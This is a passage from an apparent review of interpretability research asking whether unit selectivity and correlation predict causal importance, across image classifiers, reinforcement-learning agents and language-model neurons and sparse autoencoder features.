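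The most selective units necessarily look unimportant when judged by their effect on overall performance. If a unit's activity cannot be negative and its selectivity index is 1, it must be silent for every picture outside its preferred class. Setting it to zero can therefore affect only pictures in that class, so overall accuracy can fall by at most that class's share of the pictures. With 1,000 equally common classes, that is 0.1 percentage points, even if the network cannot recognise the class without the unit. Morcos and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, but the loss, too, could change only on pictures of the preferred class.

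*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units mattered to most classes, others only to particular classes, and some to none. The distribution of a unit's incoming weights indicated how important it was. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that the summed size of a unit's weights predicted how much damage removing it would do, both overall and to the worst-hit class. This makes sense because large weights tend to produce large activity, and removing large activity changes the next layer more. The selectivity index cancels out this difference in the size of activity.

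Redundancy lowers both measures. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment that found no benefit of selectivity when researchers removed single units but a mild benefit when they removed several together.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

Removing a unit tests a network that has learned to work with that unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked instead whether a network needs to learn selective units in the first place. They added the class selectivity index to the quantity that training minimises:

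total loss = classification loss − α S

S is the index averaged over the units in each layer and then across layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos excluded the output layer from S because it has to be class-selective for the network to classify images. They trained each network 20 times at each setting.

| Network and pictures | Mean selectivity | Accuracy |
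|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced from 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced from 0.35 to 0.12 | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 2.5-fold | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20-fold | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 5-fold | Fell by 0.5 points |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 10-fold | Fell by about 1 point |

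Rewarding selectivity instead lowered the accuracy of ResNet18, even at the smallest reward, and a strong reward (α = 5) reduced it to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance and can impair it.

The penalty could have lowered the scores of single units merely by spreading the selectivity for a class over a combination of them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the weighted sums of units with the highest possible selectivity. These maximum scores also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not merely been spread across units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum barely changed. Those layers feed the output, so class information has to be easy to read from them, regardless of how selective their single units are.

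The experiment shows that a classifier can do without strongly class-selective units, but an ordinary classifier may still use the ones it has. Similarly, networks that path integrate without grid-like units do not show what such units do in networks that have them. The bed unit mattered in AlexNet even if another network could recognise bedrooms without one. ResNet18's 2-point gain is also hard to attribute to selectivity alone, because a penalty of this kind changes many properties of a network at once. Penalties on large weights often improve accuracy too.

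Class may be the wrong variable for measuring selectivity in much of a network. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units strongly tuned to edge orientation impaired accuracy more than removing weakly tuned ones did. Early layers could plausibly compute edge orientation, but not the difference between a youth hostel and a bedroom. The band score likewise identified important units in path-integration networks when the grid score was less reliable.

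### Changing the output through selective units

Some experiments use tuning to choose units and then test a specific prediction about the output. In 2020, Bau and colleagues found units that responded to things people can name and showed that manipulating these units affected the network's behaviour. Hu and colleagues compare these results with those of Morcos and colleagues. Leavitt and Morcos also acknowledge two 2019 studies, one of translation networks and one of image-generating networks, that used selectivity to choose units for controlling a network.

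*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) tests this in more detail. Its model, Topo-Omni, arranges its units on a simulated sheet, where face-selective units form clusters. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the part of the model that processes images impaired face recognition, but suppressing units selective for bodies, scenes or objects did not. Raising the activity of units selective for a category biased the model towards reporting that category, whatever the picture showed.

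The output changed in the direction the tuning predicted, as in the experiment that shifted a monkey's reports of motion, and the effect of suppression was specific to one category. Morcos and colleagues tested whether selectivity predicts a unit's importance across a whole network and all classes, while the Topo-Omni experiments tested whether a group of units chosen for one category affects the handling of that category, so the results do not contradict each other. Artificially high activity can also show how later layers process a signal without showing how much they normally rely on it.

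Researchers still sometimes report selective units without testing whether the network uses them. Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) studied a network that used tables of patient records to predict which emergency department patients would need admission. They found a unit moderately selective for transport accidents. They describe such units as interpretable but removed none of them, so the study doesn't show whether the network uses that unit to predict admissions.

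### Faces, bodies and scenes in 35 networks

A unit may be called "face-selective" whether it responds only to faces or only slightly more to faces than to everything else. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, compared the detailed responses behind such labels. They showed 35 trained networks the pictures that neuroscientists use to locate face-, body- and scene-selective regions in people. They counted a unit as face-selective only if it responded much more to faces than to each of five other kinds of picture, and they confirmed the preference on new pictures.

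Every trained network had units of all three types, whereas none of 20 untrained networks met the same criterion for all three categories. With a looser threshold, selective units appeared in untrained networks, but their preferences did not reliably carry over to new pictures. This weakens the claim by Baek and colleagues that selectivity for faces can arise without training. It also shows that the result of an untrained control can depend on how strict the criterion is and whether researchers test the units on new pictures.

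Dipani and Ratan Murty then compared responses to 515 photographs in the networks and in eight people. After correction for measurement noise, each brain region's average response was nearly identical from person to person, with median correlations between 0.98 and 1.01 (the correction can push values slightly above 1). Even the best network fell short of this agreement by 0.25 to 0.32. Compared with the corresponding regions in people, the face-selective units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces, and the scene-selective units responded too strongly to scenes with people in them. Changing the set of test pictures also largely changed which units counted as selective.

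Dipani and Ratan Murty also left out all the category-selective units and fitted a new statistical model that used the remaining units to predict brain responses. The predictions were almost as accurate as before, and predictions from the selective units alone were substantially worse. Like Luo's decoders, the newly fitted model could get the information from other units in the layer. The researchers did not measure how well the networks performed their own tasks without the selective units, so the result is weak evidence about those units' role in the networks. The study therefore does not support the claim that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for a task, although Hu and colleagues, who include Ratan Murty, cite it as evidence for that claim.

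### Rotating the axes

All of these experiments treat single units as the natural parts of a network. But the linear layer in Banino's network could have mixed its activities differently without changing the output, provided that the later weights undid the mixing. A rotation R is one such mixing. If h is the list of activities and W the weights, the new activities are h′ = Rh and the new weights are W′ = WRᵀ, where Rᵀ undoes the rotation:

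W′h′ = WRᵀRh = Wh

After a rotation, any two pictures also produce activities that are as far apart as before.

In this example, beds and windows each appear in half of all pictures, independently of each other. Unit A responds to beds and unit B to windows. Units C and D carry the same information rotated by 45 degrees, with a constant added to C so that its activity is never negative.

| Bed | Window | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
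|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

C and D together identify every picture exactly, as A and B do. But A has a selectivity of 1 for beds, whereas C and D each have a selectivity of 0.5 for beds and also respond to windows. Removing A loses only the information about beds, while removing C leaves the network unable to distinguish a picture with only a bed from one with only a window. Both the tuning of a unit and the effect of removing it therefore depend on which mixture of the information each unit carries.

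In real classifiers, rotating a layer's activities would usually change what the network computes, because the next step usually acts on each unit separately, for instance by setting negative values to zero. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the units' own axes are special. They rotated a layer's activities at random, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero and rotated everything back, which removes a random mixture of units instead of a single one. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing real units lowered accuracy on the worst-hit classes more than removing random mixtures, but the difference in overall accuracy was very small.

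This control answers the objection from rotation for these networks by showing that a tuned unit is more than an arbitrary choice of axis. It also addresses much of the worry about chance, because the worst-hit class was chosen from the same number of classes for the random mixtures as for the single units. How strongly information lines up with single units still depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last convolutional layer, removing any one unit hurt the worst-hit classes much less, and fewer units matched a concept that people could name. In Banino's path-integration network, by contrast, grid-like units appeared only with dropout.

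### The defence of single-unit tuning

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, explain why brains and networks might favour some axes over others. Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and firing uses energy. In the table of beds and windows, squared activity can stand for energy use. Units A and B together use an average of 1 per picture, while C and D use 1.5, because mixing the two variables produces negative values, and adding a constant to remove them increases activity. A network that must keep its activity non-negative and use little energy will therefore tend to give each variable its own unit.

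The saving depends on what the pictures contain. If beds and windows always appeared together, one unit that responded to both would work just as well. Whittington and Dorrell state explicitly that the variables must occur in a wide enough range of combinations before separate units have an advantage.

They also argue that tuning can reveal which method a network uses. In one example, a network has to sort the four corners of a square into two classes. Opposite corners belong to the same class, so no straight line separates the classes. A third coordinate does separate them, by a gap that the experimenter can vary. If the gap is large, the network learns to use the third coordinate and needs only two units. If it is small, the network learns four units, each responding to one point. Both methods sort the points correctly, but the tuning curves show at a glance which one the network has learned.

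The example works partly because the researchers knew both candidate methods in advance. Whittington and Dorrell describe their case as "a long way from substantiated". They say that vision in particular needs much more work, because nobody knows the underlying method or often even the exact task. Most of their own evidence comes from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. Their argument is also about inferring a whole network's method from tuning, and it does not imply that the most sharply tuned unit will be the most important one.

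In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found consistent axes across individuals, across artificial networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. If axes were arbitrary, each network should have ended up with its own. Khosla and colleagues also report that these axes reduce the number of active neurons and the resources needed for wiring, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

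Many standard comparisons between brains and networks give the same result after the activations are rotated, so they cannot detect how individual units are tuned. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) starts from the finding that, by standard measures, three pathways in the human visual system match the same image-trained network about equally well, although they do different things. On a measure sensitive to tuning, the network matched the ventral pathway, which contains category-selective neurons, more closely than the other two.

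Dipani and Ratan Murty's results are compatible with this, since tuning can be more similar across networks than arbitrary axes would allow and still fall well short of the agreement between two people. The shared axes show that tuning is not an accident of how one network arranged its information, but they do not show that the axes correspond to classes. The networks in which Leavitt and Morcos suppressed class selectivity still recognised pictures well, and their units may have been tuned to parts and textures that many classes share, such as wheels or fur. Some units may match nothing that people have a word for, which is one reason other researchers look for features in combinations of units instead.

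## Arcade players and a virtual rodent, recorded and then perturbed

Removing a unit from an image classifier may change its answer, but not the next picture it is given. An agent's actions, however, partly determine what it observes next. If removing a unit makes an agent stand still, its later observations change, and so does the activity of every unit that depends on them. Experimenters who record an agent before and after an ablation therefore have to separate the effect of the missing unit from the effects of the new behaviour.

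### A Space Invaders player with 19 units

Jonas and Kording had lesioned a chip's transistors only one at a time. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, looked for an agent small enough that they could also lesion its parts in many combinations. Their agent plays Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. A separate network compresses each frame into six numbers. The agent receives the numbers for two frames at a time, because a single frame does not show which way a shot is travelling. It has 12 input units, six output units (one per action), one further unit, and 51 connections.

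An evolutionary algorithm produced the network by repeatedly altering the connections and weights of many candidates and keeping those that played best. The agent averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for people, so it had learned something but played badly. When it received noise instead of the game, it averaged 175.

Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned each unit by cutting all its connections and leaving the other weights unchanged. They ran 8,192 games for each lesion. Lesioning either of two input units, −1 and −9, lowered the score considerably. Most other lesions had a negligible effect, and two raised the score.

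They then cut each connection separately. The most damaging cut was to a connection from unit 0 back to itself. Yet lesioning unit 0, which removes that connection and ten others, hardly affected the score. The results of removing parts one at a time cannot explain this difference.

### The Shapley value

Fakhar and Hilgetag turned to the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. In a network, the calculation starts with every unit removed and restores them one at a time in some order. A unit's contribution in that order is the change in score when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all possible orders:

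γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of units, R is one of the n! orders, S is the set of units already present when unit i joins, and v is the score.

For example, the agent whose two units are copies of each other chooses correctly 100% of the time with one or both copies and 50% of the time with neither. Whichever of h1 and h2 is added first raises accuracy by 50 percentage points, and the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each unit a Shapley value of 25 points, whereas removing either one from the intact agent would suggest that it contributes nothing.

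The values always add up to the full network's score minus the score with everything removed. A unit that makes no difference in any combination gets 0, and a unit that usually lowers the score gets a negative value.

Nineteen units can be added in about 10¹⁷ orders, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders for the units and 1,000 for the connections. Even for such a small network, this required about 70,000 combinations of lesions.

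### A drive and a brake

Unit 0, which had seemed unimportant, had the highest Shapley value of all the units. Input unit −4 had a negative value. The connection from unit 0 to itself was again crucial. The connection from −4 to 0 had a large negative value, although cutting it alone had made little difference.

Unit 0 represents the action of doing nothing. Unit −4 excites it, and it inhibits itself through a connection to itself. In the intact agent, this self-inhibition keeps unit 0 less active than the units for moving and firing. When the experimenter cuts the self-connection, unit 0 becomes more active than those units, and the agent stands idle while the aliens shoot at it. Cutting the input from unit −4 as well removes the excitation, and the agent plays normally again. Neuroscientists call this kind of recovery, in which a second brain lesion reverses a deficit caused by the first,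 the Sprague effect, which was first described in cats.

The following made-up scores reproduce the pattern. The drive is the connection from −4 to 0, and the brake is the connection from 0 to itself.

| Connections present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 300 |
| Drive only | 100 |
| Brake only | 300 |
| Both | 300 |

If the drive joins first, it lowers the score by 200 and the brake then restores it. If the brake joins first, neither connection changes the score. The Shapley value is −100 for the drive and +100 for the brake. Removing only the brake from the intact network would lower the score by 200, while removing only the drive would have no effect.

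Removing only the drive from the intact agent would leave the score at 300, but the drive's Shapley value is negative because it does harm in networks that lack the brake. On average, nine of the other 18 units are missing when a unit is added, so Shapley values largely measure a unit's effect on badly damaged networks.

Lesioning unit 0 in the intact agent does almost no harm, so its high Shapley value must come from networks that also lack other units. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute this value to the brake. But lesioning unit 0 removes the drive's effect as well as the brake, so the brake cannot be the whole explanation.

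They point out that a Shapley value does not show what a unit computes, and they found the mechanism only by inspecting the connections they had identified using those values. They recommend using single lesions to test a stated hypothesis, not to map functions onto parts.

### Changes in pairwise correlations

Fakhar and Hilgetag also calculated the correlation between every pair of units in the intact agent. They recalculated the correlations after each single lesion and added up the absolute changes. Lesions that changed the correlations more also lowered the score more, both for units and for connections. The size of the change in correlations was unrelated to the Shapley values.

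The correlations and the single lesions agreed, so an experimenter with only those results might have trusted the resulting ranking more than it deserved. They may have agreed simply because poor play, whatever its cause, could change the correlations. An agent that stands idle sees a different game from one that moves and fires, so its input units behave differently and their correlations change. Feeding the intact agent's recorded frames to each lesioned network would separate this effect from the lesion's direct effect, because any remaining change would come from the lesion.

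Fakhar and Hilgetag did not measure tuning curves. But an experimenter searching for strongly active, well-tuned units would probably have overlooked unit 0, because inhibition keeps its activity weak in the intact agent.

### When activity and contribution differ

A single Shapley value for the whole game cannot show when a unit contributes. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024), Fakhar, Dixit, Hilgetag, Kording and colleagues calculated a separate value for every time step, letting v be the network's output at that step instead of a score. Each unit's contribution then varies over time, as its activity does, and the correlation between the two measures how well a recording of the activity would indicate the unit's contribution to the output.

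They first tried the method on 30 sine waves feeding a single artificial neuron. When the neuron simply added the waves, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave. When it also doubled the sum, each contribution doubled but still correlated perfectly with its wave. When it passed the sum through the function tanh, which squeezes any number to between −1 and 1, the contributions were distorted.

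An example with two inputs shows why. If the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the first contributes tanh(1), or 0.76. If the second input rises to 2, the first still contributes 0.76 when it is added first, but only tanh(3) − tanh(2), or 0.03, when it is added second. Its average contribution falls by almost half, to 0.40, although its activity has not changed.

Fakhar and colleagues then studied an echo state network with 36 recurrent units. In this type of network, the recurrent connections keep their random starting weights and training fits only the readout. The network had to continue a chaotic signal, using its own output as input. The units' correlations between activity and contribution ranged from positive through zero to negative, but the paper plots them in a histogram and gives no coefficients in the text. The units with the most positive correlation, the most negative correlation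 and no correlation had very similar activity but very different contributions. Another unit's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution was large. Activity and contribution also didn't match in a second network, which had 100 units and had to produce waves of a requested frequency.

Fakhar and colleagues had expected a unit's activity to differ from its contribution but still be a good indicator of it. They attribute the mismatch to what happens downstream of each unit, including the readout weights. The unit with the largest weight had a small range of activity and a large range of contributions, and the unit with the smallest weight showed the opposite.

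Readout weights can explain why a nearly silent unit contributes a lot, but not why a correlation is near zero. This readout sums each activity xᵢ multiplied by a fixed weight wᵢ, so a unit's direct contribution, wᵢxᵢ, always correlates with its activity at 1 or −1, depending on the sign of the weight. To remove a unit, Fakhar and colleagues cut its incoming and outgoing connections and let the other units react. If they had only dropped the unit from the sum and held the others at their recorded activity, every correlation would have been 1 or −1. The weaker correlations must come from changes in the rest of the network when units are missing, as Fakhar and colleagues acknowledge, or from changes to the readout, which they refitted after each removal.

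The refitting makes the contributions harder to interpret, because a new readout, like Luo's decoders, can use other units instead. But Fakhar and colleagues report that it did not affect the overall pattern.

In this network, as in the agents whose time cells Lin and colleagues lesioned, much of a unit's influence passes through other units. But the recurrent weights were random, so training could not align the units' activity with their contributions. The mismatch could be smaller in a network that learns its recurrent weights.

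### Correlation with the chosen action

An experimenter could also look for units whose activity follows the agent's actions. In the three-unit corridor agent, the unit that did so perfectly had no effect. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, measured such correlations in deep reinforcement-learning agents trained on three control tasks. One agent had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. Another had to balance a pole attached to a cart by moving the cart along a rail, and the third had to swing the pole up before balancing it. Each policy network had a first layer of 400 units and a second layer of 300.

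Meyes and colleagues lesioned blocks of neighbouring units by holding them at zero, removing between 5% and 90% of a layer. After each lesion they measured the return (the total reward in an episode) and the correlation between each surviving unit's activity and the agent's action. They then compared the return with the mean and variance of these correlations across the layer.

Meyes and colleagues expected strong, varied correlations between units to go with low returns. When they removed units 100 to 119 from the first layer in the cart-pole swing-up task, the correlations between the remaining units rose and the agent failed, as expected. The agent also failed when they removed units 270 to 289, but the mean and variance of the correlations were low. They extended their hypothesis to cover both cases, which makes it much harder to refute.

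The relationship between correlations and return also depended on the task:

| Task | Correlations that went with high returns |
|---|---|
| Swing up the pole on the cart | Low variance |
| Swing up the pendulum | High mean and high variance |
| Balance the pole on the cart | Low mean and low variance |

In the pendulum task, some lesions raised both the mean and the variance of the correlations between units and actions above those of the intact agent, and the return rose too. Strong correlations therefore accompanied better performance in this task but worse performance in another.

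These correlations describe the surviving units of a damaged agent, so they do not show whether a unit's correlation with the action in the intact agent predicts how much harm removing it will do. Meyes and colleagues could have tested this, because they had every unit's correlation in the intact agent and the return after each block was removed.

It is also unclear whether the altered correlations caused the failures. After one lesion, the agent dropped the pole, which then spun at high speed until the episode ended. An agent in that situation receives unusual observations and chooses unusual actions, so the correlations could have changed because it had already failed.

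While the intact agent balanced the pole on the cart, the combined activity of the first layer alternated between two distinct patterns, one for each direction of movement, even though most individual units correlated only weakly with the action.

Meyes and colleagues also inferred a role for each layer. Lesions of the first layer impaired performance on both swing-up tasks, whereas the balancing agent could generally still balance after losing up to half the layer. Lesions of the second layer impaired performance on both cart tasks, but the pendulum agent still performed fairly well without a third of the layer. They suggest that the first layer represents how to swing something up and the second how to control the cart. But each task had its own trained network, so chance differences between the three networks could produce the same pattern. Testing several networks per task would show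 whether the division is consistent.

### A rat's body in a physics simulator

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, studied the division of labour within a single network that performs several tasks. They based the virtual body on measurements of laboratory rats and gave it 38 controllable degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. A camera on the head supplies small colour images. Other sensors measure joint positions, the body's acceleration and contact between the paws and the ground.

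The agent learned four tasks:

- running along a corridor and jumping over gaps;
- collecting orbs in a maze;
- climbing out of a hilly bowl;
- tapping an orb with a forepaw and tapping it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100 milliseconds.

It received no signal identifying the task and had to work this out from what it saw.

The network has two recurrent parts, a core and a policy. The core receives information from the camera and the body and is trained to predict future reward. The policy has one to three layers and produces the movements. It receives both the core's output and direct sensory input. Each layer has 128 units.

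Merel and colleagues recorded the units during 25 trials of each task. Activity in the core typically changed over 1 to 10 seconds, and activity in the policy layers within a fraction of a second. To find out what each layer encoded, they tested whether similar movements came with similar activity across the layer. By this measure, the policy layers encoded fast movements better than the core did. When the agent used the same movement in different tasks, activity was fairly similar in the policy layers but differed in the core. Merel and colleagues concluded that the core provides a task-specific signal that steers the policy layers towards movements they can reuse in many tasks.

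They also found that units in both parts peaked one after another between the two taps. Sorting units by peak time always produces a sequence, but these sequences also recurred reliably each time the agent repeated the behaviour.

### Stopping a jump and starting a spin

Merel and colleagues then perturbed two trained agents during the tapping task. These agents reliably reached the orb by rearing up or by making a spinning jump. The researchers ranked the units by how strongly their activity changed during these movements, then lesioned sets of the top-ranked units by holding them at their mean activity.

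Lesioning 64 units in the final policy layer disrupted the spinning jump. After lesions of movement-modulated core units, the agent could still make the jump but sometimes missed the orb. At several lesion sizes, lesioning policy units also reduced task success more than lesioning core units did.

Merel and colleagues also replaced units' activity with the average pattern recorded during a particular movement. In the policy layers, this sometimes made the agent spin during the tapping task, depending on its posture and what it was doing. The effect was more reliable in layers closer to the output. Activating core units rarely caused a spin and instead produced occasional dashes, like those many of the agents made when searching the maze.

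The recordings had linked the policy layers to movement and the core to the task, and the results of both perturbations were consistent with this. The activation experiment is more persuasive because it produced a specific movement. Damage to a policy layer could spoil a jump in many ways, but it is unlikely to produce a well-formed spin.

### Agreement between layers and agreement between units

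Even so, this agreement is a weak test of tuning. With only two parts and two proposed roles, a random assignment would be right half the time. A ranking of 128 units could be wrong in many more ways.

An engineer who knew the network's design could also have predicted, without recording any activity, that policy lesions would harm movement more than core lesions. The core can affect movement only through the policy layers, which can still use the senses directly when the core is damaged. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that the roles they found match the training objectives, and they treat the match as a check on their methods. The match does show that the recordings led to a correct description of a known design.

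The lesions by Merel and colleagues do not test the ranking of units within a layer. They removed 64 units, which is half of a layer, so removing any other 64 might also have disrupted the jump. They describe no comparison with randomly chosen units. Nayebi and colleagues and Redman and colleagues both made this comparison when they removed grid-like units, and it greatly changed how important those units appeared.

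Tuning can be a good guide to the roles of layers even when it is misleading about the roles of individual units. Suppose a jump modulates two policy units by 8 and 6, and removing them lowers the success rate by 1 and 3 percentage points, respectively. The jump modulates two core units by 3 and 1, and removing them has no effect. On average, the policy units are more strongly modulated and matter more, but within the policy layer, the more strongly modulated unit matters less.

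An experimenter could test the ranking by lesioning the 64 most strongly modulated units of the final policy layer, then restoring them and lesioning the other 64. If the jump failed equally often in both cases, a unit's modulation would not predict its importance, even though the description of the layer as a whole was correct.

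## Neurons and features found by correlation in language models

Unlike the virtual rodent, which acts by moving its joints, most software agents now run on large language models and act by writing commands that other software carries out. Researchers study the neurons in these models using tuning curves and pairwise correlations adapted to text.

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The model is usually a transformer, which consists of a stack of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a layer of several thousand neurons. Heads and neurons add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. After the last block, the model rescales this sum and converts it into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

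### Top-activating text as a tuning curve

Text has no natural axis to divide into bins, so researchers run the model on a large collection of text and list the passages that activate a neuron most. A person or another language model then describes what these passages have in common, and this description is used in place of a tuning curve.

A description based on the passages that activate a neuron most strongly covers only the peak of its tuning curve. If a neuron responds strongly to commas and half as strongly to all other punctuation, its top passages will all contain commas, and the description will probably mention nothing else. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that descriptions can also be inconsistent when researchers use different collections of texts.

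### Matching neurons across five copies of GPT-2

Pairwise correlations can show whether a neuron's tuning is specific to one training run. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They ran all five on the same 100 million tokens and correlated every neuron in the first copy with every neuron in the other four. The medium-sized version has 98,304 neurons, so each pair of copies gives 9.7 billion correlations.

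The best of 98,304 correlations may be fairly high even for an unremarkable neuron. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also correlated each neuron with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer of the other copies, much as Zhou and colleagues did when they rotated the activities of image classifiers. A neuron's excess correlation is:

excess = average over the four copies of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

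If a neuron's best matches average 0.75 and its best mixtures average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. Only 1,253 neurons (1.3%) in the medium-sized model were universal, compared with 4.2% in the small one.

The copies are not connected to one another, so two matched neurons correlate only because both respond to the same text. The match is strong evidence that training tends to produce this tuning, but it doesn't show that the neurons have the same effect on their models' outputs.

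Most of the matched neurons were easy to describe. Some responded to a particular word, others to the previous token, the position in the text, or a topic such as medicine. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a neuron that responded most to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it.

### Neurons that lower what they respond to

Gurnee and colleagues also calculated each neuron's direct effect on the logits by multiplying its output weights by the unembedding matrix. In later layers, many neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as years. Others lower the logits of such a set, and these suppression neurons are most common at the very end of the network.

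Suppression neurons are much more active when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. The direct effect of one such neuron is to make years less likely. An experimenter who read its top passages would find that a year often came next, and might correctly infer that the neuron is related to years but wrongly conclude that it makes the model more likely to predict one. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons become active when a year is plausible but not certain, and correct other neurons that push the prediction too far.

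Another neuron had one of the largest sets of weights in the model but almost no direct effect on which token scored highest. Gurnee and colleagues explain that the model divides the residual stream by its standard deviation before computing the logits. If a neuron adds a large amount in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the logits, the division shrinks everything else. For example, two tokens with logits of 2 and 0 have probabilities of 88% and 12%. Halving the logits changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%, so the ranking stays the same but the model is less confident.

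To test this explanation, the researchers fixed the neuron at increasingly high values and did the same to 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The neuron made the predictions much less confident but left the rank of the correct token mostly unchanged. Raising its activity sometimes made the model more confident, so they suspect the mechanism is more complicated.

Gurnee and colleagues chose this neuron by its weights, so the intervention doesn't test whether having a match in other models makes a neuron important. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tested that by zeroing matched neurons in five copies of the small GPT-2. Near the end of the period they studied, 5.7% of neurons passed the threshold of 0.5, compared with 11.3% at a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. Zeroing the matched neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, especially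 in the first layer, while zeroing unmatched neurons had hardly any effect.

Correlation across models therefore seems to find neurons that matter, but the comparison has problems. Nandan and colleagues describe the control as zeroing all the unmatched neurons. That would be about 95% of the total, and it is hard to believe that a model could lose so many and still predict almost as well. They describe no control that zeroes only as many neurons as were matched. The matched neurons may also matter because of their large weights, which Gurnee and colleagues had found to be typical of such neurons. In image classifiers, the size of a unit's weights predicted how much damage removing it would do.

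### Sparse autoencoder features

Because so few neurons had a match, Gurnee and colleagues concluded that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of a model's behaviour. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and one concept may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore often analyse features, which are directions in the activity of a whole layer.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such directions from recordings of the first. It re-expresses a layer's activity x as a longer list a, then reconstructs x from that list:

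a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

The function σ sets low values to zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction x̂ and a list a with mostly zero entries. Each entry of a is one feature's activation, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. A feature that is active only for text about birds, for example, can be easier to interpret than any neuron that contributes to it.

Features have a problem similar to the one Gurnee and colleagues studied. According to Hu and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that individual features can differ between independently trained autoencoders, but the spaces those features span together are reproducible. A feature with a clear description may therefore reflect only one of several ways to divide up the same activity.

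### Describing features by what they do

Automatic descriptions of a feature are usually based on the text that activates it most. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared this method with two others based on the model's output. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that produces the logits and lists the tokens whose scores the feature would change most. The other amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random passages and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In all three methods, a language model writes the description from the evidence.

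The researchers tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description, and five that should not. The description passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model containing it wrote passages of up to 25 tokens, then did the same with two random features. A language model had to pick which of the three sets of passages matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

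Descriptions based on top-activating text generally did best on the input test. For neurons in a version of Llama 3.1, they passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the first output-based method and 74% for the second. The order reversed on the output test. For features of the residual stream in Gemma 2, descriptions from top-activating text passed 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% and 54.9% for the output-based ones.

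These scores are lower after correcting for guesses. If the judge recognised some features with certainty and guessed the rest, it recognised 24% from the input-based descriptions and 35% from the better output-based ones. Most descriptions of either kind would then fail to identify what their feature does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy, so the judge may be responsible for some of the failures.

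The two kinds of description can also complement each other. One feature was active mainly in sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it promoted words about war. Together, these suggest that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions of each of 100 features by hand and found that 41% of the pairs were similar and 13% had no clear relation. In the rest, one description was a more general version of the other, or the two combined into a fuller account. But they included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so agreement is probably less common among features in general.

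Output-based descriptions also helped researchers find inputs they had missed. A feature is called dead if no text in the collection activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts using the tokens and descriptions from the two output-based methods, and activated 62% of a sample of dead features in the residual stream and 9.1% in the neuron layers. The tuning curves of these activated features had been flat because the collection lacked the right text. In most cases, a prompt with a single ordinary token was enough to activate them.

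These methods can describe only effects that show up in particular tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give features that track position as an example of what the methods may miss. In an agent that uses tools, a feature might make the model check a file before deleting it. No particular token represents that caution, so a list of the tokens the feature promotes could miss its most important effect.

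### Choosing features for steering

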